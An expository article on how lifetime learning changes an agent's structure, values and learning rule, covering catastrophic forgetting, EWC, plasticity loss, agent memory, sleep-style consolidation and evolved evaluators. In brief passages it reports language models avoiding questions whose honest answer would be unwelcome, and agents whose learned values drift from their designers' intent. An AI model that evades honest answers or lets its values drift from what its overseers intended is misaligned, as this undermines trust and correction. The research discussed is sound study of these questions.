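# How Lifetime Learning Changes an Artificial Agent's Structure and Values

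## What can change when an agent learns

An artificial agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, which affect what it observes next. Examples include a warehouse robot and a language model (a program that produces text) connected to a browser and a set of files. Lifetime learning is the change that an agent's own experience causes while it operates, as opposed to changes that evolution or its designers made beforehand. Often the agent only gains knowledge or skill, but lifetime learning can also change what it pursues and how it learns from then on.

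Two research traditions study how learning changes an agent. One is adaptive-behaviour robotics, where researchers build real or simulated robots based on simplified models of animal nervous systems. They want to know how an agent with a few built-in preferences can come to behave well in surroundings it has no prior description of. In *Value and reward based learning in neurorobots*, Krichmar and Röhrbein (2013) call a value system "a basic assumption of what is good and bad for an agent". They see robots with value systems as a way to test theories of the brain and build better learning machines. Researchers also study how evolution and learning each contribute to behaviour. In *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues start from the hypothesis that genes only partly specify behaviour, and that a sense of good and bad shapes the final response.

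The other tradition is AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Its researchers ask whether an agent ends up with the values its makers wanted, and whether further learning changes them. Roboticists usually see a newly acquired value as a sign that the system works, while alignment researchers would want to check the value first.

### How present-day agents learn

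Most current agents run on neural networks, which use a long chain of arithmetic to turn an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are called weights, and a large network has billions of them. Training uses a procedure called gradient descent. A program compares the network's output with a target, works out for each weight whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the error, and shifts each weight a little in that direction.

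Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can supply the right answer in advance. The agent tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, that indicates how well it has just done. The training procedure then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Because the reward may arrive long after a good action, the procedure also has to estimate which earlier actions contributed to it. The agent's policy is its way of choosing actions at a given time.

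A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection. Its developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, to give it particular skills and ways of responding. After that, they normally freeze the weights and release the model. The context, which is the text the model receives with each request, still varies from one use to the next. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) lists instructions, demonstrations, strategies and evidence as what developers put there. Context can completely change an answer without changing the weights, but its effect ends when the text is removed.

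An agent with frozen weights can still learn if a program saves notes from each task and puts the relevant ones back into the context later. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent built on the language model Mistral Large stored verdicts and corrections this way. Its success rate on single attempts was 2.6 times that of a baseline with a fixed store of documents. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the notes an agent retrieves change its actions, and its actions determine what it can learn next.

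Researchers have also begun to change weights after release. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared this approach with learning through context on four benchmarks. Learning through context gave the largest gain of any single method, and adding reinforcement learning on the weights raised the average further. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model with 27 billion weights edit those weights itself. They gave it access to its weights, its graded answers and a way to test its edits, but blocked gradient calculations. Its best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems it had never seen. A 9-billion-weight model from the same family made edits that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

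### Structure, value system and learning rule

A small model helps to keep track of all this. At time t, describe the agent by a triple (Sₜ, Vₜ, Lₜ). S is its structure, everything it consists of at that time: weights, network layout, stored memories, tools and code. V is its value system, the part or property that rates outcomes and so steers its choices and its learning. L is its learning rule, the procedure that turns experience into changes. An experience eₜ (what the agent observed, what it did and what came back) produces the next triple:

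(Sₜ, Vₜ, Lₜ), eₜ → (Sₜ₊₁, Vₜ₊₁, Lₜ₊₁)

The current rule Lₜ carries out the step, and it may put a different rule in its own place.

The closest published formal model is in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a language-model agent by its architecture, underlying models, context and tools. All four would fall under S here. A function f takes the agent, the record of what it did and the feedback it got, and returns a new agent. Values appear only outside the agent, as a utility function U that scores its performance on each task, and the designer looks for the f that maximizes the total score. This is a sensible way to set up the engineering problem, but it has no way to record that the agent has come to pursue something other than U, or that f itself has changed. V and L therefore need to be represented separately.

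An agent's behaviour alone does not determine where its structure stops and its learning rule begins. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a learning rule as a function that takes the agent's history so far and picks one member from a set of base agents. With a neural network, each possible setting of the weights is one base agent, and gradient descent is one rule for picking the next. The paper proves that any agent in any environment can be understood as switching between the members of a set of base agents, and that infinitely many sets fit this description. V can also be hard to locate. In a robot with a separate module that simulates dopamine, an engineer can point to much of the value system, but in a language model V is a property of the weights and context together. The triple sorts changes by their effects, and the machine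 need not have three separate parts.

V and L cannot change without S changing too, because whatever realises them is part of the structure. That leaves four cases, and an imaginary robot that delivers parcels in an office building can illustrate them all. Its makers built it to rate a delivered parcel as good and a collision or a flat battery as bad, and it updates a map of the building after every trip.

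Suppose builders close a corridor on the second floor. The robot meets the barrier, marks the corridor as closed and from then on takes the lift to get around it. Only S has changed. The robot would still rank the same outcomes in the same order, and if the corridor reopened, it would relearn the old route in the usual way.

Now suppose the people in the third-floor kitchen hold doors open and clear a path, so deliveries there nearly always go well. After some months, the robot drives to the kitchen even when it has nothing to deliver, and it takes kitchen parcels ahead of urgent ones for other floors. S and V have both changed. The robot has acquired a new value, because it now gives being in the kitchen a high rating of its own, but it still learns by the procedure it started with.

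A long renovation could change S and L without changing V. Corridors open and close every week, so the robot, which used to weight all past trips equally when it updated its map, comes to rely mostly on trips from the last few days. It forgets old layouts quickly and learns new ones after a single trip. This is meta-learning, learning that changes how later learning works. An observer wouldn't notice the difference from a single delivery, only from how the robot adapts the next time the layout changes.

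In the last case, all three change. Tenants complain about noise, and the robot comes to rate avoiding complaints above delivering parcels. It also begins to store only the trips that drew a complaint. The two changes reinforce each other, because a loud but welcome delivery leaves no record that could shift the ratings back. Such a change is hard to judge because the robot is doing better than ever by its new ratings but worse by its old ones.

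All four histories could lead the robot to take the same detour past the lift. To tell them apart, an observer would have to change the conditions, such as by reopening the corridor or emptying the kitchen, and watch what the robot does and how quickly it adjusts.

### Four things that go by the name of "values"

The second and fourth cases depend on what the robot values, and researchers use the word "value" for several different things. One is the reward signal, which defines the goal of a reinforcement learning problem. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that a trained agent does not necessarily want reward. In its account, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", so rewarding a robot for picking up litter strengthens whatever internal routines led the robot to put the litter in the bin, and the resulting agent may seek out litter without caring about reward.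 This description of the mechanism seems right. The essay also claims that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value reward primarily and for itself, but this is a prediction about which routines training strengthens, and the mechanism alone does not guarantee it.

The signal an agent learns from may also differ from the one its designer cares about. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) distinguish extrinsic reward, which defines the task and expresses the designer's preferences, from intrinsic reward, which is meant to help the agent learn. The delivery robot's makers want parcels delivered, but they might also reward the robot for entering unfamiliar corridors. In robotics, the signal need not be a reward. Krichmar and Röhrbein say that curiosity, harm, novelty and uncertainty can also carry value.

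A value function, in the technical sense, is a learned estimate of the future reward to expect from a situation or an action. Riding the lift earns the robot nothing, but deliveries tend to follow, so the lift gets a high estimate. Whether this already counts as an acquired value depends on whom one asks. It does in the robotics literature surveyed in *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (Yang, 2023), where an agent starts with innate values and through experience becomes sensitive to stimuli that could not have triggered a value response by themselves. An alignment researcher would probably also ask whether the estimate would fade with more experience if the lift stopped leading to deliveries. The robot treats the lift as a means if the estimate would fade, and as something like an end if it would persist.

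Designers can blur this distinction before any learning starts. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe that reward functions often mix people's terminal goals, which they pursue for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which they pursue because they lead to something else. If the robot's makers rewarded it for time spent in the lift because they thought lift rides lead to deliveries, they would have built their own belief about means into its reward.

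Language models add a complication because they can make statements about what matters. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses a distinction from economics between stated preferences, which are the principles a model gives in answer to general questions, and revealed preferences, which are the patterns in its decisions in concrete cases. A model might endorse honesty in general but slightly distort the truth for a particular user.

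*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of revealed preference so far. The team offered 20 language models pairs of tasks and required each model to start the one it picked, whereas many earlier studies had posed only hypothetical choices. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This feature lowered a question's rating by about 310 points on a chess-style scale, which means a model would pick an otherwise equal alternative roughly 86% of the time. The team argues that training objectives do not easily explain many of these preferences, because developers often reward models for doing tedious work. The exact figures warrant some caution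 because several models strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a certain position, which the team had to correct for statistically, and the models that labelled the questions agreed with one another only moderately.

The values a model appears to have also depend on how the question is asked. *Mind the Gap* (2026) varied whether models could give a neutral answer. When models could answer the general questions neutrally, their stated preferences agreed much better with their forced choices in concrete cases. When they could answer neutrally in the concrete cases, many kept saying that it depends or that they had no preference, and agreement fell to around zero or below. To show that an agent's values changed over its lifetime, researchers therefore have to ask in the same way before and after.

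In the triple, V is whatever steers the agent's choices and learning. Revealed preferences are the best evidence about V, and stated principles are weaker evidence. The reward signal helps produce V in a trained agent but can differ from it.

### Three timescales

The timing of a change also matters. Zheng and colleagues define an episode as a run of interaction that lasts until the task ends, such as one delivery. A lifetime can contain many episodes. A slower process outside the lifetime, either evolution or design, sets the structure, values and learning rule an agent starts with.

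One of their experiments involves all three timescales. An agent searches a set of rooms for an invisible goal, which stays in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and moves when the next lifetime begins. Within an episode, the agent follows its policy. Over the episodes, an intrinsic reward reshapes that policy. At the end of the lifetime, the policy is reset to random weights. Only the intrinsic reward function carries over, after an outer procedure has adjusted it to increase the extrinsic reward earned over a whole lifetime. Ideally, this function would reward visits to new places until the agent finds the goal, and then reward going straight there. The team found that learned reward functions can encourage this kind of exploration.

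Their set-up also shows how easily one can mistake a fixed value system for a changing one. Because the reward function takes the agent's entire lifetime history as input, it can reward a visit to a room early in life and give no reward for the same visit later, even though its parameters have not changed. An observer who saw the agent lose interest in unexplored rooms might wrongly report a change in V.

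For a language-model agent, pretraining and fine-tuning count as design, and a single task or conversation is an episode. The agent has a lifetime of learning in between only if something carries over from one task to the next. Gao and colleagues count an update as self-evolution only if it has a persistent effect on the agent's policy, which a passing instruction does not have. If someone tells the delivery robot to keep quiet this afternoon, the instruction affects only that afternoon. If the robot saves the instruction in a file and rereads it before each trip, the effect lasts as long as the file does. Over time, such material can also become part of the agent's basic way of working, which Cai, Hao and colleagues (2025) call knowledge internalisation in *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning*. Deleting the file would then no longer be enough to undo the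 change.

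## How experience and memory change an agent's structure

Whether anyone can undo what an agent has learned depends largely on where the experience is stored. It may have changed the network's existing weights, added new parts to the network, or been saved in a file outside it. People can read a file and delete it. A change spread over billions of weights is much harder to find, and the only sure way to remove it is to go back to an earlier copy of the network.

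### Overwriting existing weights

Suppose the delivery robot recognises doors with a neural network, and every door in its first building was wooden. In a new building with glass doors, it makes mistakes, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to make similar mistakes less likely. The training procedure can discard each example after computing the adjustment, leaving only a tiny change in many weights.

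The robot needs those same weights to recognise wooden doors. Gradient descent reduces error only on the current examples, so it will change these weights whenever doing so helps with glass doors. After enough glass doors, the robot may fail to recognise wooden ones at all. McCloskey and Cohen described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

One remedy, called replay, is to keep some old examples and mix them in with the new ones. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) doesn't need the old examples while the network learns a new task. Its designers, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), took the idea from the brain, which protects old skills by making the synapses behind them harder to change. Once the network has learned task A, EWC estimates how much each weight matters to A. During task B, a penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value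 like a spring, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) writes out the quantity that training then minimises:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. Fᵢ is the weight's importance to A, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. To estimate Fᵢ, a program runs the network on examples from A and measures how steeply the log-probability of the right answer changes with the weight. It then squares the slope for each example and averages the squares. The resulting values form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 200 examples gave a good enough estimate.

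A network with only two weights is enough to see the effect. Suppose task A left both weights at 1, and A depends heavily on the first (F₁ = 8) and very little on the second (F₂ = 0.5). For task B, the best value of both weights is 3, and the error is L_B = (θ₁ − 3)² + (θ₂ − 3)². Each weight settles where the pull of task B, 2(3 − θᵢ), equals the pull of the spring, λFᵢ(θᵢ − 1). With λ = 1, the first weight stops at 1.4 and the second at 2.6. If F correctly describes how fast the error on A rises, three strengths of penalty give these results:

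| λ | θ₁ | θ₂ | Rise in error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 17.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 2.60 | 1.28 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.57 | 0.09 | 5.85 |

The error on B was 8 before training. Without a penalty, the network learns B perfectly but performs badly on A. With λ = 1, it removes about two thirds of the error on B and gets only slightly worse at A. With λ = 10, it stays almost as good at A but learns little of B. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity trade-off, because protecting old knowledge also restricts new learning. EWC eases the trade-off when two tasks rely on different weights, as the second weight here shows, but it can't do much when both tasks need the same weight at different values.

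*Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) points out that EWC's original derivation covers only two tasks and that critics have questioned using its penalty for many tasks. EWC also rates the importance of each weight separately, so it can miss a pair of weights that matter only in combination.

### Keeping a skill while its internal code changes

EWC protects a skill by protecting the weights behind it. Experiments by Si and Qin (2026) in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* suggest that a network may not need this much rigidity. They trained an image network on a sequence of tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After each task, they showed it the same test pictures from the first task and recorded the pattern of activity each picture produced, which is the network's internal code for that picture.

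Under plain sequential training, the network soon lost the ability to do earlier tasks. A strong EWC penalty kept the codes nearly frozen, but the network learned later tasks poorly. With replay, the network retained earlier tasks best and kept learning, but its codes for the old pictures moved further from the originals with every new task. Layers near the output changed faster than layers near the input. Pictures of the same class still formed clusters, although the clusters moved. A fourth method, which holds the network's outputs steady but leaves its weights free to change, gave intermediate results.

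Si and Qin found much the same in a recurrent network, which carries its activity over from one moment to the next. They taught it 18 tasks modelled on laboratory tests of cognition. With replay, its accuracy stayed at 95% or more in nearly every test, but the correlation between its earliest and latest codes for the same trial fell to 0.59, where 1 would mean no change.

Si and Qin also tested replay on the image network with an added penalty on changes to the codes for the first task. Stronger penalties reduced these changes but did not improve accuracy on the first task, and they lowered accuracy on new tasks. Suppressing changes in internal codes can therefore impair later learning, at least in this network. The changes may be useful in themselves, or the penalty may have also blocked weight changes that the new tasks needed for other reasons. Si and Qin leave both explanations open.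 They also caution against using the comparison to rank the methods, since they did not match them for how well each one retained old tasks and learned new ones.

With replay, the network's codes changed a great deal while it kept sorting the old pictures correctly. A changed code is therefore weak evidence that an agent's concepts have changed, and even weaker evidence that its values have. Anyone monitoring an agent's internals risks a false alarm by treating a changed code as proof of either.

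### Losing the ability to learn

After long training, a network can also lose plasticity, meaning that it becomes bad at learning new things, whether or not it still remembers the old ones. Reinforcement learning researchers had already noticed that early learning could harm later learning. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated the problem directly in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), the forerunner of a 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained standard networks on thousands of ImageNet tasks in sequence and found that the ability to learn the next task could decline severely.

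Their remedy, continual backpropagation, combines gradient descent with regular resets, in which a few units that contribute little get new random weights. A network's initial random weights leave it many ways to adapt, but ordinary training uses up this variety without replacing it. The resets solved the problem in the team's supervised experiments and in a preliminary reinforcement learning experiment.

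Those networks were small by current standards. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested whether greater size prevents the problem, using models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The researchers trained the models on text in several other languages and checked how well each could still learn Vietnamese. Larger models lost plasticity later, but doubling a model's size less than doubled the amount of training before the decline. The decline also appeared when the mix of languages never changed, so abrupt switches between tasks can't be the whole cause.

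The study predicts that even large models will lose the ability to adapt efficiently if training goes on long enough. The largest model it tested had about a hundredth as many weights as the model that Fan and colleagues let edit its own weights. The prediction for current models therefore assumes that the trend continues well beyond the sizes tested.

### Growing new parts

An agent that stores new experience in new parts doesn't have to overwrite the old ones. *Lifelong Learning with Dynamically Expandable Networks* (2017) presented a network that adds capacity as tasks arrive. It performed at least as well as a separate network for each task, with 11.9% to 60.3% as many weights.

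The simulated animals in *Learning and Decision-making in Artificial Animals* (Strannegård, Svangård and colleagues, 2018) learn mainly through growth. Their one goal is to keep needs such as energy and water satisfied. An animal's memory is a graph, a set of nodes with arrows between them. At birth it may contain only needs, sensors (for "green" or "blue", for example) and actions. For each combination of sensor, action and need, the animal estimates how the action will affect the need, and it adjusts the estimate after each attempt.

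When an outcome shifts a trusted estimate by more than a set threshold, the program tries to add a new node that would have predicted the outcome better. It first tries AND nodes, which become active when two existing nodes are active at once. If none predicts well enough, it tries SEQ nodes, which become active when one node follows another.

*Evolution and Learning in Artificial Ecosystems* (Strannegård, Xu and colleagues, 2018) describes a frog that has learned to eat on green squares and drink on blue ones. When it lands on a turquoise swamp square, which activates both its green and blue sensors, it drinks, vomits and loses water and energy. The surprise leads it to add a node for "green and blue" with a negative estimate for drinking. In another world, where the water is poisonous whenever a blue square comes after a green one, the frog adds a node for "green, then blue".

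Old knowledge survives because the animal uses and updates only the most detailed active nodes. On a turquoise square, that is now the "green and blue" node, so the estimate for plain blue water doesn't change no matter how often the swamp makes the frog sick. If a network stored both facts in shared weights, learning one could change the other.

The graph can also shrink. The program deletes a combined node when its estimates are about the same as those of a simpler node for every action and every need. Two estimates count as about the same if their difference, divided by the sum of their sizes, is below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, the program would treat 0.52 and 0.5 as about the same, but not 0.6 and 0.5.

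In simulations, the ability to add nodes determined whether an agent survived. In a world of grass, water and swamp, a sheep added an AND node at step 25 and survived, while an otherwise identical sheep that could not add AND nodes died. In a world where poisoned water always lay next to sand, a sheep added a SEQ node at step 75 and survived. Its counterpart, which could not learn sequences, died at step 100.

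These worlds contain only a few kinds of square, and Strannegård and colleagues say that much work remains on testing the model at scale. The number of possible combinations is one likely difficulty. In the first of the two papers, the program keeps estimates for candidate nodes as well as real ones, and a graph with a total of 1,000 sensors and combined nodes would have almost 500,000 candidate AND pairs. In *Lifelong Learning Starting From Zero* (2019), the group later combined growth with conventional training. This neural network starts with no nodes. It adds nodes to memorise new inputs, adds others that generalise from those, removes nodes of little use and fine-tunes its weights by gradient descent.

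The animals also show how values can shape structure. Only surprises about energy, water or some other need lead to new nodes, so a pattern that never affects a need adds none. A thirstier species in the same landscape could form different concepts.

### Writing things down

An agent can keep notes in a file or database without changing its network. The agent or its software selects what to write, which is difficult. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains that Claude, the company's language model, has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what will come next. A later process, which Anthropic calls dreaming, reorganises the memory and corrects mistakes.

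*Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) lists further problems. A store that keeps everything grows without limit, and one that compresses heavily may discard something vital. Long contexts take more compute to process, and models use them less well. A frozen model also can't adapt to fundamental changes in its surroundings, however good its notes are.

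*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning (2026)*, which appeared in July, compared weight updates with notes under a single procedure. Each model went through several stages of training, and after each stage the researchers tested it on all of them to see what it had forgotten and whether earlier stages had prepared it for later ones. They tested eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Some methods rewrote the model's instructions or kept a written playbook, others changed its weights, and two compressed long contexts.

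The tasks in the first sequence were using software tools, answering questions about finance, and answering questions about biology, in that order. One of the text methods, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. It raised accuracy on finance by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when it revised the same instructions for biology. Evidently, forgetting can occur through changes to text as well as to weights. Only self-distillation finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks. It trains the weights on new material while pulling the model towards the answers its earlier version would give.

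Another test used monthly copies of Wikipedia. The model had to learn facts that had changed between November 2025 and February 2026 and retain the rest. In the appendix, after the researchers removed cosmetic edits from the data and gave credit for partly correct answers, self-distillation neither harmed the old facts nor taught the model the new ones. This weakens their interpretation of the main results, where self-distillation lowered the model's score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15, which they took as a sign that it corrupts knowledge it should leave alone. Reinforcement learning on the weights produced the clearest gain in the cleaned-up test, reaching about 0.22 on the last batch of changed facts, against 0.17 for the untrained model.

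The most realistic test used chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail, where each step depended on the one before. For example, the agent might have to create a label, rename it and then apply it to an email. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, completed 32.4% of three-step chains without help and 46.5% with a playbook of advice it had compiled from earlier attempts. The team did not hold out separate chains for testing the playbook, so part of this rise may come from advice about chains the agent had already seen.

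Changing the weights also helped. Qwen3-8B completed no three-step chains before fine-tuning on successful runs by Qwen3-32B, and 40.0% afterward. These figures do not show whether using notes or changing weights works better, because the two models differed in size and the smaller one learned from the larger one's successes. Neither method worked well on long chains. The fine-tuned model completed 20.0% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains.

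The researchers conclude that text methods alone are not enough in most of the conditions they tried. This seems fair for a model of this size with its reasoning mode switched off, as it was in most of the tests. They acknowledge that larger models or models that reason at length might behave differently.

### Moving memories from fast to slow storage

Dorovatas and colleagues propose that agents use a long-term memory to adapt quickly and occasionally update their weights to incorporate what has accumulated in that memory. Researchers at Google have developed a related scheme that works inside the network.

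*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a model as a set of smaller learning problems, one inside another. An ordinary language model's memory consists of a context that changes with every word and weights that stay frozen. Nested learning adds a chain of weight blocks that update at different rates between these two extremes. One block might update every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. Each block accumulates the corrections from gradient descent during its interval, then applies them together.

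The faster block in this example updates ten times before the slower one changes once, and each update can erase something. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, therefore add a sleep phase just before a block updates. During sleep the model takes in little or no new data and works on what it already has:

1. The program calculates the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
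2. It adds a small set of new weights, called a low-rank expert, to the slower block. A full expert for a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs would need 16 million weights, but a low-rank one of width 16 needs only 128,000.
3. It sets up two versions of the model. The teacher is the model as it stands, with its recent learning intact. The student has the fast block's new weights and the untrained expert.
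4. It trains the expert, and nothing else, until the student's predictions match the teacher's on text that the two versions generate themselves. The student also practises completing passages by the teacher and earns reward for matching them in meaning and wording.
5. It applies the fast block's new weights, clears out any experts that earlier sleeps had added to that block, and switches on the new expert in the slower block.
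6. The model then "dreams", which here means writing practice texts about recent material. A randomly chosen extra expert mixes in unrelated knowledge. The program selects the most promising texts and a few random ones, trains a separate copy of the model on each, and rewards the model for texts that improved the copy.

Behrouz and colleagues call the transfer in steps 3 and 4 knowledge seeding. Unlike in most distillation, the student is larger than the teacher, so it has room for the recent material without losing what the slower block already held.

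In one experiment, the model had to answer questions about a passage it had studied but could no longer see. Accuracy was 31.9% before it studied the passage and 33.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. It reached 46.7% with SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data, and 48.9% with the full sleep procedure. When the sleep procedure left out dreaming, accuracy was 35.7%. Most of the gain on this test came from the practice texts produced during dreaming, and the improvement over SEAL was modest.

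The transfer between blocks mattered more when the model learned to translate from two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on its context alone lost most of what it had gained. A model with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. The added expert's extra weights made only a small difference in mathematics, where Qwen3-8B scored 79.2% on a 2024 competition with the expert and 78.2% without it.

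Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post from October 2026, presents the method as a way to free models from a fixed knowledge cutoff, the date after which they have learned nothing new. A model may still run out of capacity, however. In practice, designers can build in spare weights from the start and switch them on as needed. Faster blocks can reuse their experts after passing on what they hold, but the slowest block has nowhere to pass its memories, so it keeps filling up.

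The matching in step 4 covers whatever the teacher writes, without separating facts from preferences. If recent experience had given the model a new preference, sleep could also carry it into the slower weights. Behrouz and colleagues report benchmarks of knowledge and skill, which would not show whether this happens.

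## Built-in value systems that guide learning

A short list of built-in needs determined what Strannegård's simulated frogs could learn. Many artificial agents similarly have a fixed evaluator that rates how well the agent is doing, and these ratings control which experiences have a lasting effect. In terms of the triple, V stays constant while guiding the changes in S.

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that an animal can only learn to behave better if something evaluates the results of its behaviour. If the animal had learned that evaluator too, it would have needed another one to guide that learning, and so on, so at least one evaluator must be innate. Pleasure and pain serve as evaluators in many animals, but only because evolution made them correlate roughly with what helps and harms reproduction.

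### One signal for the whole network

*Value-dependent selection in the brain* (Friston, Tononi and colleagues, 1994) presents an influential model of how an innate evaluator could work. Certain groups of brain cells respond to events that mattered during evolution. Their fibres spread widely through the brain and release substances that affect how much the connections between other cells change. If an action leads to something good, this signal strengthens the connections involved, making the animal more likely to repeat the action. A simulated nervous system in the paper learned in this way to look towards a visual stimulus.

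A built-in value system specifies a good result but not how to achieve it. A value system for reaching, for example, might become active whenever the hand comes close to its target, whatever the muscles did to get it there. The same value system can then train arms of different lengths and strengths.

Barandiaran (2004), in *Adaptive Behaviour, Autonomy and Value systems*, gives the general form of the learning rule, which roboticists Pfeifer and Scheier had used:

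Δwᵢⱼ = η · V · zᵢ · zⱼ

Δwᵢⱼ is the change in the connection from cell i, whose activity is zᵢ, to cell j, whose activity is zⱼ. V is the value signal, and the learning rate, η, is a constant that scales each change. Researchers call this a three-factor rule because the change depends on V and both activities.

Suppose a light appears on the left of a simulated eye. A cell that detects light on the left has an activity of 0.9. It connects to a "turn left" cell with activity 0.6 and a "turn right" cell with activity 0.1, and both connections have a strength of 0.200. The eye turns left, the light lands in the centre of its view, and the evaluator sends out a value signal of V = 1. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the connection to "turn left" grows by 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.054, to 0.254. The connection to "turn right" grows by 0.009, to 0.209.

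If the eye had turned right, the two activities would have been swapped. With V = −1, the connection to "turn right" would fall to 0.146 and the one to "turn left" to 0.191. Either way, the eye becomes more likely to turn left next time. If V were zero, no connection would change, however active the cells were.

The value signal usually arrives after the action, so z has to be a stored average of recent activity. This makes the rule imprecise, because it also strengthens connections that were active at the time but didn't contribute to the success. Connections can also grow without limit unless the designer adds a constraint.

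### Letting the evaluator evolve

The evaluator can evolve, so designers do not have to specify it by hand. In 1991, Ackley and Littman evolved one in a simulated world of plants, trees, walls and carnivores. Each agent had two small neural networks. The evaluation network turned the agent's sensory input into a single number that rated its present situation. The action network turned the same input into a move. Agents inherited the starting weights of both networks, but only the action network changed during life.

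After each move, the agent compared its new rating with the previous one. If the rating had gone up, training made that move more likely in that situation, and if it had gone down, less likely. The agent repeated each update until the action network's output matched a successful move or differed from a failed one, up to a fixed limit.

For example, an agent whose evaluation network gave higher ratings near plants would learn to approach them. If the network gave higher ratings near carnivores instead, the agent would learn to approach those and would probably die before it had many offspring. Selection therefore improved the evaluation networks by acting on the behaviour that agents learned from them.

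Ackley and Littman compared agents that both evolved and learned with agents that only learned, only evolved, had fixed random weights, or moved at random. Populations that combined evolution and learning lasted longest, and learning alone did better than evolution alone. However, they gave no error estimates or statistical tests, and they left out settings needed to repeat the work, including the learning rates.

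Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the experiment on a grid of 100 by 100 squares. They ran 4,000 trials of each condition. A trial ended when every agent was dead or after 2,000 steps, so the figures measure how long populations lasted:

| Condition | Mean survival (steps) | Median survival (steps) | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
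|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 888 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 844 | 347 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 799 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 766 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 748 | 92 |

Adding learning to evolution extended mean survival by about 239 steps, while adding evolution to learning extended it by only about 61. The learning-only agents inherited nothing, so selection had not tuned their evaluators, yet they outlasted agents with fixed weights. These results support lifetime learning more strongly than evolved values. Learning may have helped the learning-only agents just by getting them to abandon moves that kept making their situation worse.

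The short trials may have put evolution at a disadvantage. Ackley and Littman followed some populations for more than three million steps and reported two effects that take many generations. In the first, the Baldwin effect, behaviour that agents once had to learn, such as approaching plants, gradually became innate through ordinary selection. In the second, which they called shielding, good innate behaviour can protect a bad evaluator from selection. Once agents approach plants from birth, a mutation that makes the evaluator rate plants as bad may do too little harm for selection to remove it. An innate value system can therefore decay after the behaviour it taught becomes innate.

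Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced both networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules. These agents survived an average of 1,277 steps with evolution and learning, and 1,149 with learning alone, so using rules instead of networks affected survival more than evolution did.

Batali and Grundy note that Ackley and Littman's evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these directly determined which agents died and which reproduced. To test whether evaluators could evolve from less obvious information, Batali and Grundy used worlds with 16 possible states and four actions, where nothing indicated which features affected fitness. In one world, each state was a string of four binary digits and each action flipped one digit. States with two ones raised fitness, and states with three or four lowered it.

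In some of these worlds, the populations evolved evaluators that were fairly accurate but tended to misrepresent the world in systematic ways. These distortions often improved the agents' behavior, so an evaluator can guide learning well without measuring fitness accurately.

### Why the best reward may not be fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto turned this idea into a formal framework in 2009. They distinguished the fitness function, which judges an agent's life from outside, from the reward function, which the agent learns from. In a simple notation, the optimal reward function is:

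r* = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns from reward function r over its lifetime, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over the environments the agent might face. The best reward function is the one that gives the agents learning from it the highest average fitness.

Real agents have limited time and ability, and Singh and colleagues found that such agents can become fitter by learning from a reward that differs from fitness than by learning from fitness itself. If an agent could always work out the best course of action from what it knew, no other reward would do better than fitness.

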